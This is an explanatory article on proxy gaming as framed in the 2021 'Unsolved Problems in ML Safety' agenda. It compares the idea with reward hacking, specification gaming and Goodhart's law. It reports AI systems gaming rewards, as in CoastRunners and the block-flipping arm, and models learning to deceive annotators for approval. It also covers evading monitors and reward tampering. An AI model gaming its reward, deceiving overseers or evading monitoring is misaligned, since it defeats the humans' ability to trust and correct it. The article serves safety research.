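# Proxy gaming in the 2021 machine-learning safety agenda

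## What is the 2021 machine-learning safety agenda, and what is a proxy?

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, and proxy gaming means scoring well on the proxy by exploiting the gaps between the two, at the goal's expense. A student who picks easy courses to raise a grade average is gaming a proxy, and so is a program that collects points in a racing game without racing. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes proxy gaming in a research agenda for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error, with few hand-written rules. The agenda was written to set out which safety problems were open and ready for work. It defines machine-learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but extreme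 events. It divides this research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and a fourth area now called systemic safety. Proxy gaming is listed under alignment, although the proposed remedies come from robustness and monitoring.

### Goals, proxies and optimizers

A goal is an outcome that somebody wants, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. Hendrycks and colleagues mention happiness, good judgment and human autonomy as goals that are hard to measure. The managers of a video site, for example, may want viewers to be glad of the time they spent there, but use clicks and watch time as a proxy because they can record them. A proxy works well as long as what people do to raise it also advances the goal.

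The agenda's first example comes from colonial India, where a governor of Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras. The goal was to have fewer cobras in the city, and the proxy was the number of dead ones people handed in. While hunting was the only way to get a dead cobra, each one handed in meant one fewer in the wild. Then residents began to breed cobras and kill them for the bounty, which raised the count without reducing the wild population. In the version economists like to tell, the government then cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their now worthless snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before.

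Hendrycks and colleagues tell the bounty story with the words "as the story goes", and they are right to be cautious. The economist Bibek Debroy, in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), found little historical evidence for it, and Friends of Snakes, an Indian group, concludes that it almost certainly never happened. The story is a parable about how a count can stop serving its purpose, and it is not evidence of how often that happens.

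The breeders in the story are optimizers. An optimizer is any agent or process, such as a person, company or algorithm, that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. The optimizer is an algorithm in another of the agenda's examples, which did happen. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

Some vocabulary is necessary first. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions in some environment) receives a number, the reward, as it acts. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. Training consists of adjusting the policy, over very many attempts, so that the total reward goes up. In symbols, if the agent follows policy π and collects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, training looks for the π that makes the expected total

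J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

as large as possible. The designers care about some other quantity, G(π), which says how well the policy does what they had in mind. Usually nobody has written G down. J is the proxy for it, and the training algorithm is the optimizer.

The game was CoastRunners, a boat race that human players understand to be about finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. On average it scored about 20 percent above human players, and its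 score was higher than anyone could reach by completing the course in the normal way.

Hendrycks and colleagues retell the episode in one sentence, mentioning that the boat went the wrong way, caught fire and collided with other boats. The game awarded points for hitting targets, not for the fires or crashes, which happened along the way and did not stop the score from rising.

The cobra breeders in the story knew what the governor wanted and took his money anyway, but the boat agent had no such goal to disregard, because no part of its reward represented finishing the race. The lagoon was the highest-scoring strategy that training had found so far. Proxy gaming therefore requires a gap between J and G and a search thorough enough to find it, but it does not require bad faith or even any representation of the goal.

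CoastRunners came with a score that could serve as the reward, but most tasks do not. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers often train a reward model, a neural network that learns to score a system's outputs, usually from people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. The system is then trained against those scores. This adds a second proxy, since the network approximates the judgments and the judgments approximate the goal. OpenAI had already suggested human feedback as a way to avoid failures like the one in the lagoon. In the same post, it warned that if a neural network extrapolated a reward from many similar games to a new one, it might have regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. Much of the later work on proxy gaming concerns learned rewards, often under the name "reward hacking", a term that overlaps with "proxy gaming"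 but is not always defined the same way.

### The authors and their intended readers

When the agenda appeared on 28 September 2021, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini was at Google, and John Schulman was at OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems whose lead authors were Amodei and Christopher Olah. Hendrycks and colleagues call their own list a revised and expanded collection that benefits from five years of hindsight, and say that robustness and parts of alignment extend themes of the earlier one. Their additions include capabilities that emerge unexpectedly in large pretrained models, and dangers in the setting where people deploy a system.

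"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also argues that the work should not be delayed. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense, according to which about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. It also gives the example of the internet, which was designed without safety or security in mind and is still not secure after decades of patches.

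The paper is meant for ordinary machine-learning researchers. Hendrycks explained why in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment. He wanted more than a third of the machine-learning research community to work on safety, so the discussion had to reach beyond the few people already convinced. He proposed to win the others over with interesting problems and prestige for solving them, which he thought would work better than arguments from alignment philosophy. The paper leaves out terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) because he called research confined to AGI a "nonstarter" for most academics and many people in industry.

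They treated existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, in much the same way, by leaving it implicit, hinting at it, or writing "permanent catastrophe". For example, the appendix grades each problem for importance, and the top two of the three grades are for problems where progress would directly reduce the risk of permanent catastrophes.

The agenda's reasoning can be hard to follow because the paper does not always make clear which danger solving a given problem is meant to prevent. Hendrycks partly addressed this in the Alignment Newsletter, where he explained how each problem bears on existential risk. He gave most problems a sentence or more, but for proxy gaming he wrote only "Obvious".

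### The four areas

Robustness research aims to build systems that keep working in unusual or hostile conditions. One of its problems is adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep working on inputs designed to make it fail. For example, if a neural network screens software for malicious code, an attacker can alter a malicious program to get it past the network. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the alteration need not be small or hard to see, as long as the network fails to detect the program.

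Monitoring research helps human operators notice hazards and inspect their models. It includes anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour that differ from what a system was trained on or is expected to do. A useful detector must catch most real anomalies and raise few false alarms, or its operators will stop paying attention. Detectors in 2021 fell well short of this. For example, those built for large-scale images could not reliably identify previously unseen random noise as anomalous.

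In this agenda, alignment means giving systems objectives that represent human values and having the systems pursue those objectives safely. Proxy gaming is one of its five problems. Another is value learning, the attempt to build better approximations of what people care about so that, for instance, a recommender system optimizes for its users' wellbeing and not just their clicks.

Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce risks in the setting where models operate. A model can behave as its makers intended and still do harm if it runs on insecure software and an intruder takes control of it. One problem in this area is therefore machine learning for cybersecurity, which includes models that detect intrusions or find and patch flaws in ordinary code. Another is better forecasting for officials and commanders who may have to make decisions about powerful systems in a crisis. Hendrycks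 said in the Alignment Newsletter that readers could also think of the area as technical research for reducing governance risks.

### Risk and the wet floor

A footnote in the appendix ties the areas together. A hazard, in its terms, is anything with the potential to cause harm. In one wording of the footnote, Hendrycks and colleagues treat risk as the amount of exposure to a hazard multiplied by the hazard's harmful effect, which depends on how vulnerable the exposed party is. A fuller wording also counts how much of the hazard there is to begin with, so that

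risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

The agenda's example is a wet floor. Drying the floor with a fan reduces the hazard, which corresponds to systemic safety. Warning signs, if people heed them, reduce exposure by keeping people off the wet patch, which corresponds to monitoring. Young adults face less risk than the elderly on the same floor because a fall injures them less, and this lower vulnerability corresponds to robustness.

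Suppose a lobby floor is wet for 10 hours a week, 20 people cross it during each of those hours, and one crossing in a thousand ends in an injury. The expected number of injuries is 10 × 20 × 0.001, or 0.2 a week. A fan that halves the wet hours reduces this to 0.1. A sign that turns away three in four walkers reduces it to 0.05 alone, or to 0.025 with the fan. If everyone who crosses is elderly and the chance of injury is one in two hundred, the expected number without either measure is one a week.

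The footnote gives no wet-floor example for alignment, which is meant to make the system itself less hazardous. One example would be a cleaning machine that leaves less water behind. The fan and the machine both affect the first factor, the amount of hazard, but the machine is the source of the water, while the fan is part of the surrounding building. The agenda distinguishes alignment from systemic safety in the same way.

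The puddle example only partly fits proxy gaming. A sign that keeps most people away from a puddle removes most of the risk because the puddle stays where it is. An optimizer keeps searching, and if one gap in a proxy closes it may exploit the next, so the factors are not independent in the way the multiplication suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the product only as a way to think about risk. In a separate table of hazards, they mark proxy gaming as related to adversaries and deception.

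### Changes between versions

The online record of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists five versions, dated 28 September, 30 October and 25 December 2021, and 29 April and 16 June 2022. Two changes in wording between versions matter for what follows.

The fourth area was called "External Safety" in the 2021 versions and is called "Systemic Safety" in the abstract that now accompanies the paper online. Hendrycks (2023) also uses the newer name, in a summary with the same title, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The area's two problems, cybersecurity and informed decision making, stayed the same.

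The other change affects alignment. The 2021 abstract described it as "steering ML systems", while the online abstract describes it as "reducing inherent model hazards". Steering a system means pointing it at the right objective. An inherent model hazard is a danger in the model itself, above all that it pursues the wrong goals. Described as reducing such hazards, alignment fits into the risk product alongside the other areas. The footnote changed in the same direction. In one wording, alignment makes systems avoid creating hazards, and in the fuller one, it makes the systems themselves less hazardous. However, the abstract inside the June 2022 PDF still has "steering ML systems".

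## Why did the agenda count proxy gaming as an alignment problem?

The body of the agenda treats alignment as a problem of objectives. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their section on alignment by remarking that most technologies are tools without goals, whereas future machine-learning systems may be more like agents. What such a system does depends on the objective its developers give it, so a faulty objective leads to faulty behaviour. On this view, proxy gaming belongs under alignment because a proxy that an optimizer can game is a faulty objective. However, Hendrycks and colleagues look for the fixes in two other areas.

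The agenda first discusses who chooses the objective. A company may give its system a goal that serves shareholders better than the public. According to the agenda, the economy roughly maximizes material wealth, and past a certain level more wealth no longer goes with more emotional wellbeing. Wealth is therefore also a proxy for wellbeing, although the agenda does not call it one. The agenda then turns to the technical problems that would remain even if the goals were ideal.

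### Four difficulties with objectives

Objectives, they argue, can be hard to specify, hard to optimize, brittle, and prone to unintended consequences.

Value learning deals with specification, which is also difficult in law, where even a very long statute leaves people to interpret its spirit. Researchers in value learning try to build a better proxy, for instance by training a model to predict which experiences people find pleasant. They can count it a success if the proxy agrees with people's values in the situations they think to check, whereas proxy gaming concerns the situations they did not think of. A proxy may match human judgment in nearly every case people have checked and still fail once an optimizer steers towards the few that remain.

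Even a well-specified objective can be hard to pursue. Immediate pleasure often conflicts with what makes a life go well, so a search that moves by small improvements may settle for quick pleasures. Large systems also break their objective into smaller goals for their parts, and a part may pursue its own goal in ways that harm the whole. In both cases the system fails to achieve its objective. The boat in CoastRunners had the opposite problem, because it pursued its stated objective extremely well.

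A brittle proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but fails under strain. Hendrycks and colleagues put two research problems under this heading, proxy gaming and value clarification, because they see two sources of strain. Optimizers expose a proxy's faults by searching for them, and future events expose them by changing the circumstances the proxy was designed for. Suppose a city measures how sociable its residents are by the hours they spend in conversation. That would have been reasonable until people could spend their evenings talking to a chatbot, after which the measure would fail even if nobody were trying to raise it. The agenda mentions such chatbots as one of several questions about values that people may have to face in the future. It proposes building systems that can reason about ethics at an expert level and find structural faults in a proxy, perhaps starting with one that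 does well in the philosophy olympiad. Nothing in that proposal resembles a defence against an attacker, so the agenda groups the two problems by what goes wrong rather than by how to fix it.

The last difficulty is unintended consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues describe cases where the optimizing agent is not trying to subvert the proxy, but the outcome is one that neither the agent nor whoever set the proxy intended. Their examples are the engineers who modernized the world and hastened climate change, and the online platforms that maximized clickthrough rates as a proxy for enjoyment and got many users addicted. Most of the remedies they suggest would make agents more cautious, for example by having them prefer reversible actions and leave alone the parts of their surroundings whose value is unclear.

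Intention is an awkward test for proxy gaming, because the boat agent, the agenda's main machine-learning example, did not mean to subvert anything. A more workable test is whether the departure from the goal itself raises the score. By this test, circling in the lagoon was gaming, while the fires and collisions were side effects. The clickthrough case looks like gaming too, at least if addicted users click more. Hendrycks and colleagues also use clicks to show why values are hard to specify, so the same example could illustrate three of the five alignment problems. These problems overlap, but this matters less than it might, since they all concern an objective and what a system does with it.

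### One network scores and another searches

The agenda's argument for robustness rests on a one-sentence thought experiment. In it, developers train a neural network to encode a utility function, which takes a description of an outcome and returns a number for how good that outcome is. They then give another agent, perhaps a second neural network, the task of making that number as large as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that this agent has an incentive to find and exploit any errors in the learned function.

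A little notation shows why. Let U(x) be how good outcome x really is, Û(x) the score that the network gives it, and e(x) the network's error, so that

Û(x) = U(x) + e(x).

The optimizer searches for the x with the largest Û(x). A high score can come from an outcome that is really good, which makes U large, or from one that the network badly overrates, which makes e large. The optimizer receives only the score, and a point of error raises it as much as a point of real value. When real improvements are hard to find and large errors are easy to find, the search will tend to select outcomes with large errors.

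Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, each with a true value between 0 and 10 points. The network scores 999 of them to within half a point but gives 14 to the other, which is worth only 2. A developer who checks 50 plans at random has a 95 percent chance of missing the bad one and would reasonably conclude that the network is accurate. An optimizer that compares all the scores picks the bad plan every time, because no other plan scores above 10.5, so the network's average accuracy is a poor guide to how good the chosen plan will be.

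Attackers exploit image classifiers in much the same way. To make what is called an adversarial example, they start from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and adjust the pixels, step by step, in whatever direction raises the score of a wrong label. An attacker is looking for errors, while an optimizer raises its score through either real value or error, but both run the same kind of search and find the same weak spots. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that the adversary may be a fairly simple training procedure such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in many small steps. When one model supplies the feedback for training another, exploiting the feedback model is part of the training objective.

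The optimizer is in some respects less constrained than the attackers that researchers usually study. Much of the work on adversarial robustness allows the attacker only tiny changes to a given input, whereas an optimizer can propose any output. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that developers may be able to defend an unreleased model that outsiders can only query, if the attack relies on few queries. A reward model lacks this protection because the optimizer queries it repeatedly during training.

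The 2021 agenda recommends making learned reward functions adversarially robust and testing them regularly for loopholes. In a 2022 series of posts on pragmatic AI safety, Hendrycks described the hope that once gaming becomes difficult enough, an optimizer will do better by pursuing the real objective. He suggested that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimize. But in the same post he wrote that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. He also listed the objection that two sufficiently intelligent systems might collude, in which case making one more robust to the other would hardly help.

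### Human approval and deception

For the monitoring half of the remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues focus on proxies based on human approval, though they expect many of the same methods to help with other proxies. Approval is a flawed proxy because people sometimes approve of things they have misunderstood. A false but convincing answer fools a human judge in roughly the way an adversarial example fools a classifier.

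Steinhardt (2023), in *Aligning Massive Models*, a talk on the same problem, described training as asking a system to convince the annotator that it is doing a good job. Actually doing a good job is only one way to do that. Annotators may be unable to tell advice that helps in the long run from advice that only sounds helpful now, and they cannot judge from a single answer whether it adds to political polarization. He said that such training already seemed to produce models that made up facts or, when users caught a mistake, told them they were wrong.

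He called an output deceptive if it misleads people and earns more reward as a result. The definition leaves out intent, which he said he did not know how to define, so it covers a system that has merely learned to produce confident falsehoods because they score well. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly write in the agenda's section on monitoring that agents may come to deceive people without malice, because deception helps to maximize approval.

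The agenda suggests that anomaly detectors could help to spot false or deceptive statements, watch an agent for unexpected activity, and help operators decide when to stop it. Research on honesty could produce models that assert only what they believe. Other systems could check claims that would take a person too long to verify, possibly through an adversarial process for finding the truth. The agenda cites a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

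Unlike the robustness proposal, most of this leaves the proxy unchanged. Developers can retrain a reward model on the inputs that fooled it, but they have much less scope to retrain human judgment, so it makes sense to give the judges better information and watch the system for signs of trouble. The risk is that the system will learn to evade the monitor too. The agenda gives two precedents. Digital organisms in an experiment by Charles Ofria evolved to detect when they were being observed and played dead until the observation ended, and Volkswagen built cars that evaded emissions monitoring. Steinhardt likewise expected an arms race between systems and annotators, because a more capable system has more ways to earn reward and annotators find it harder to rule out the bad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues propose robustness and monitoring as remedies but don't test either, and the experiments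 came later.

### How the appendix rates the problem

The appendix compares all twelve problems in the agenda. One table lists the risks that progress on each problem would directly reduce, another lists the hazards it would help with, and a third rates each problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability with one to three dots each. The rows for proxy gaming and three other problems are below.

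| Problem | Risks reduced | Hazards addressed | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | Individual systems; future | Known unknowns; adversaries and deception | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | Individual systems; future | Known unknowns; adversaries and deception | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | Individual systems; operations; future | All five | 3 | 2 | 3 |
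| Unintended consequences | All four | Unknown unknowns; emergence | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The four kinds of risk are to the reliability of individual systems, to the organizations that operate them, to institutions and society, and to all of these in the future. Known unknowns are hazards that people have identified but do not fully understand, and unknown unknowns are those nobody has identified. An emergent hazard appears only as a system grows or as its parts come together. The remaining hazard is the long tail of rare and extreme events.

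Proxy gaming has three dots for importance, which means that progress would directly reduce the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. Its two dots for neglectedness mean that it gets some attention at leading conferences or that related problems are well studied, and its two for tractability mean that researchers can expect steady progress. Value learning has the same ratings. Adversarial robustness has one dot for neglectedness because it was among the ten most researched topics at the leading conferences, and anomaly detection has three for tractability because Hendrycks and colleagues saw easy gains still to be made.

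In the tables of risks and hazards, proxy gaming has the same marks as adversarial robustness. It is the only alignment problem marked for adversaries and deception. Value learning is marked only for known unknowns, and unintended consequences shares no hazard with proxy gaming. The tables thus group proxy gaming with a robustness problem, although the text puts it under alignment.

Two details of the agenda's table are harder to explain. First, the cobra bounty and the academics who chase citation counts are institutional failures, yet proxy gaming has no mark for institutional risk. The table covers what progress in machine learning would directly reduce, so the agenda may include these stories only as analogies. Second, adversarial robustness has only two dots for importance and proxy gaming has three, although Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that adversarial robustness is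 "needed for proxy gaming". If solving the more important problem depends on adversarial robustness, progress on it should matter about as much. The gap may come from the word "directly" in the definition of the ratings, since better robustness helps only when somebody applies it to a reward model. By 2022 Hendrycks was telling the two-network story under adversarial robustness and had raised its importance to three dots.

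The dots reflect the authors' judgment, and the authors describe them as a rough sketch. According to Hendrycks in the Alignment Newsletter, some well-informed researchers told the authors that some of the alignment problems were unimportant, while others said the same problems were the most critical in the document.

### Sorting by fault and sorting by remedy

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list that Steinhardt and Schulman helped to write, had already sorted its five safety problems by cause. Reward hacking and harmful side effects come from a wrong objective function. The other problems come from an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, or from undesirable behaviour during learning. Reward hacking corresponds closely to proxy gaming, and side effects to unintended consequences, so the agenda keeps the two problems together, as the earlier list did. Hendrycks and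 colleagues do not say whether proxy gaming is among the parts of alignment that extend the 2016 list, but it probably is, given the overlap in authors and subject.

Even sorting problems strictly by remedy would leave part of proxy gaming under alignment. In CoastRunners, the game computed its score correctly, and no neural network made an error. Adversarial robustness would not have helped, because a perfectly robust version of the score would still have rewarded the boat for circling the lagoon. The designers had chosen to reward the wrong thing, and the same is true of the cobra bounty and students' grade averages. The natural remedy in all these cases is a better objective, which value learning tries to provide.

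The two-network case is different because the scoring network may have learned the right objective and still be wrong about some outcomes. Under Hendrycks's 2022 definitions, robustness is about reducing a model's vulnerability to hazards from outside sources, and alignment is about hazards that arise because a model pursues the wrong goals. The problem is one of robustness for the scoring network, since the optimizer is an outside hazard to it, and one of alignment for the optimizer, since the flawed score is the goal it pursues. Both classifications are correct, and which one a researcher gives depends on which network they have in mind. In practice, developers often release the trained optimizer and keep the scoring network, so the danger to users is a system with the wrong goal.

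Sorting problems by remedy helps researchers see what to work on. A specialist in adversarial examples who reads that learned reward functions need defending can start work right away, whereas "the objective is wrong" doesn't suggest a remedy. This suited an agenda meant to recruit ordinary machine-learning researchers. But sorting only by remedy might have hidden proxy gaming among the many applications in the crowded field of robustness. The agenda instead gives it a separate entry under alignment, with three dots for importance and a cross-reference to robustness, where the relevant tools are.

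In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that searching for a single "root cause" assumes a straight chain of events, while failures in complex systems usually have several causes that feed back into one another. They think it more useful to ask how various factors contributed. They were writing about hazard analysis, but their argument is also a reason to distrust sorting research problems by fault. When an optimizer exploits an error in a reward model and nobody notices, it is fairly arbitrary to call the objective the cause and the missed warning a mere circumstance.

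The agenda also offers another way to divide much of the field, into AI security, transparency and machine ethics. Security would cover defending a proxy against optimizers, transparency would help people see what a system is doing, and machine ethics would cover some of the work on better objectives. Proxy gaming falls under more than one of these headings too, which suggests that the difficulty of classifying it comes from the problem itself more than from any particular set of headings.

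### Layers of protection

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the agenda into four areas, but in their conclusion they call these areas "interconnected and interdependent". They use the detection of proxy gaming as an example of how anomaly detection serves the other areas. They illustrate the idea with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each safety measure is a slice with holes. A hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up, so adding even an imperfect slice helps.

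The layers of protection against proxy gaming might be a well-chosen objective, a reward model that resists exploitation, a monitor that flags odd behaviour, and secure software around the whole system. If the objective has a gap, the monitor may still detect the resulting behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this layering defence in depth. Their formula for risk multiplies three factors, one of which is the amount of hazard. Systemic safety works on all three, and the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact.

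This explains why one problem can have its cause in one area and its remedies in others, but the layers may still fail against an optimizer. If three layers each miss one bad output in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one bad output in a thousand gets through all three. That is a large improvement for ordinary accidents. However, an optimizer that tries many thousands of outputs may find one that gets through, and if that output scores well, training will make it more common. The layers give the most protection when the optimizer is not rewarded for passing them, for example when developers keep a monitor's verdicts out of the training signal.

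The division into areas still separates questions that need different evidence. Alignment researchers ask whether the proxy represents what people want, which they can answer only by studying people and their values. Robustness researchers ask whether it still measures the same thing under strong optimization, which they can test by attacking it. Monitoring researchers ask whether an operator would notice in time if it stopped doing so. Hendrycks himself lists, among the criticisms of anomaly detection, that it finds hazards in a model without removing them, and that engineers of other dangerous technologies prefer prevention to protection. An operator may stop a system because of an alarm, but would still need a better goal for the next system.

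Success in one area does not guarantee success in another. Suppose a video site has a model that predicts clicks perfectly, that no optimizer can fool, and that a team monitors constantly. The site's recommender would still optimize for clicks, whether or not viewers were glad they had spent time there.

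## Is proxy gaming the same thing as reward hacking or Goodhart's law?

Proxy gaming and reward hacking are nearly the same behaviour, and Hendrycks treated them as equivalent in a 2023 talk. They differ mainly in scope. Researchers usually speak of reward hacking when the proxy is a trained system's reward, while the agenda's proxies also include grade averages, citation counts and bounties. Goodhart's law is broader than either. It describes what happens to measures when people optimize for them, and it applies even where nobody exploits anything, for instance when a measure contains random error and people pick whatever scores highest. None of these terms has a single agreed definition, so how much they overlap depends partly on which definitions one uses.

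### The names before 2021

Steinhardt and Schulman had already written about the behaviour in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where it is called "reward hacking". In that paper, reward hacking happens when the designer's objective has a clever and easy solution that formally maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The running example is an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up might make messes to clean.

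The paper gives six sources of reward hacking, and Goodhart's law is only one of them. As an example of Goodhart's law, a designer might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, reward it for using bleach, and end up with a robot that pours bleach down the drain. Another source is the use of abstract concepts in rewards. Rewards often refer to such concepts, which a neural network may have to learn, and an agent can exploit the network if some inputs receive extremely high scores. The learned proxy in the agenda's two-network argument was therefore not new in 2021.

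Some of the agenda's remedies were not new either. The 2016 paper's ten suggestions include training learned rewards to resist adversarial examples and building a reward function that searches for situations the system rates highly but a person would rate low. They also include trip wires, which are weaknesses that developers deliberately leave in a system and watch so that they can stop it if it exploits one. In the agenda's terms, trip wires are monitoring and the other two suggestions are robustness. The two papers share authors, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence, but the 2016 paper gives these remedies no special weight and says that resistance to adversarial examples would deal with only some kinds of reward hacking.

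Researchers at DeepMind preferred the term "specification". In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built eight kinds of small test world on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each world has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, hidden from the agent, which measures what the designers want. A world poses a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

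One of the worlds is a simplified CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the performance function measures its progress around the track. An agent that steps back and forth on one arrow tile collects as much reward as one that goes around the track. Leike and colleagues called this "reward gaming" and classed it as a specification problem, noting that reward functions are usually only proxies for desired behaviour. They classed attacks by adversaries as a robustness problem, as the agenda does.

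Specification soon became a heading for the whole field. According to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened the blog in 2018 by dividing technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) kept "reward hacking" as the general term and divided it into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, which may be a learned model. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by altering the code or the memory where the reward is stored. Developers can in principle solve gaming by improving the reward model, but a better model doesn't stop an agent from bypassing it. Preventing tampering requires secure software, hardware and feedback, which is closer to the cybersecurity work the agenda places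 under systemic safety than to adversarial robustness.

The line between gaming and tampering has moved since 2017. Another of that year's test worlds rewards an agent for the number of tomato plants that look watered, and the agent can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. In 2017 this was an example of reward gaming. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) counts corrupting the information that reaches the reward function as tampering, and defines tampering to exclude gaming. Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna worked on both the paper and the test worlds.

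Specification gaming is the broadest of the older terms. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use it for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The term also covers simulated robots that exploit errors in the physics of their simulator, agents that tamper with their reward, and a student who copies homework.

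| Work | Name for the behaviour | Where it belongs in the scheme | Where adversaries belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Reward hacking | Wrong objective function | Adversarial examples are one source of reward hacking |
| Leike and colleagues | Reward gaming | Specification | Robustness |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | Reward hacking, divided into gaming and tampering | Challenges for learned rewards | Adversarial inputs are one source of reward gaming |
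| Krakovna and colleagues | Specification gaming | Misspecified task | No separate place |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Proxy gaming | Alignment, under brittle objectives | Robustness, with a cross-reference from proxy gaming |

All five works trace the behaviour to a faulty objective or reward, so the agenda followed precedent when it put proxy gaming under alignment. It differed from the earlier works by naming robustness and monitoring as the key to a solution.

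The phrase "proxy gaming" may have originated in the agenda, but the idea of gaming a proxy is older. The closest earlier wording is in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which describes adversaries who "attempt to game the chosen proxy". The similarity is weak evidence that the phrase came from that paper, because people have long spoken of gaming a metric.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

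The agenda draws explicitly on Goodhart's law. Hendrycks and colleagues print a popular version of the law beside their paragraph on remedies for proxy gaming. They also borrow a phrase from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them for control purposes. The law doesn't explain why they collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

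The regressional effect is the simplest. Suppose a measure M is the sum of the goal G and some independent noise N, so that

M = G + N.

As in the two-network argument, a search for high scores favours error as well as real value. If G and N both have mean zero and follow normal distributions, the expected value of the goal, given a score of m, is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)),

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a proxy score of 10 predicts a goal value of 5. The same answer holds for other distributions if G and N share the same one, because neither is then more likely than the other to account for the ten points. If only their variances match, one half gives the best straight-line prediction and may be wrong for particular scores.

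Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect is unavoidable when the measure is inexact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest kind to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", meaning Bayes's rule for updating on evidence. Both are right, because the rule cannot remove the noise but can prevent a noisy score from misleading the person who chooses. Suppose one candidate scores 10 on a test whose noise has the same variance as the goal, and another scores 8 on a test with a quarter of that noise variance. The first candidate has an expected value of 5 and the second has 8 ÷ 1.25, or 6.4, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

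In this simple model, a higher score still predicts a better outcome. A score of 12 predicts an outcome of 6, which falls short of 12 but is better than 5. The regressional effect alone is therefore not proxy gaming, because raising the score does not make the expected outcome worse.

That changes if the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the measure as the sum of the goal and an error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Picking the highest score is then worse than picking one slightly below it. The agenda's two-network argument depends on rare, large errors of a similar kind.

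In the extremal effect, optimization pushes the system outside the range in which people observed the relation between measure and goal. Suppose the measure is x, the amount of some activity, and the activity's value is G = x − 0.05x². Someone who has only seen amounts between 0 and 2 would find that G rises almost as fast as x. But G peaks at 5 when x is 10, returns to zero at 20 and falls to −15 at 30. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute this version to an oversimplified model. In another version, the world or the measuring instruments work differently in the extreme region. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

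The causal Goodhart effect occurs when someone intervenes on a measure that has no direct influence on the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with reward models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model that has learned to score length will favour long answers, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. The plainest case in Manheim and Garrabrant is a teacher who changes the grades, which breaks the link between grades and learning even if nobody misunderstands anything.

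The adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goals. That agent may anticipate how a regulator will use a measure and act first, or it may respond to an incentive the regulator has created. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second kind a cobra effect, after the story of the cobra bounty. They don't treat the adversarial effect as a wholly separate mechanism, because the agent often works by producing one of the other three effects. For example, people who breed cobras for the bounty are, in causal terms, manipulating the metric.

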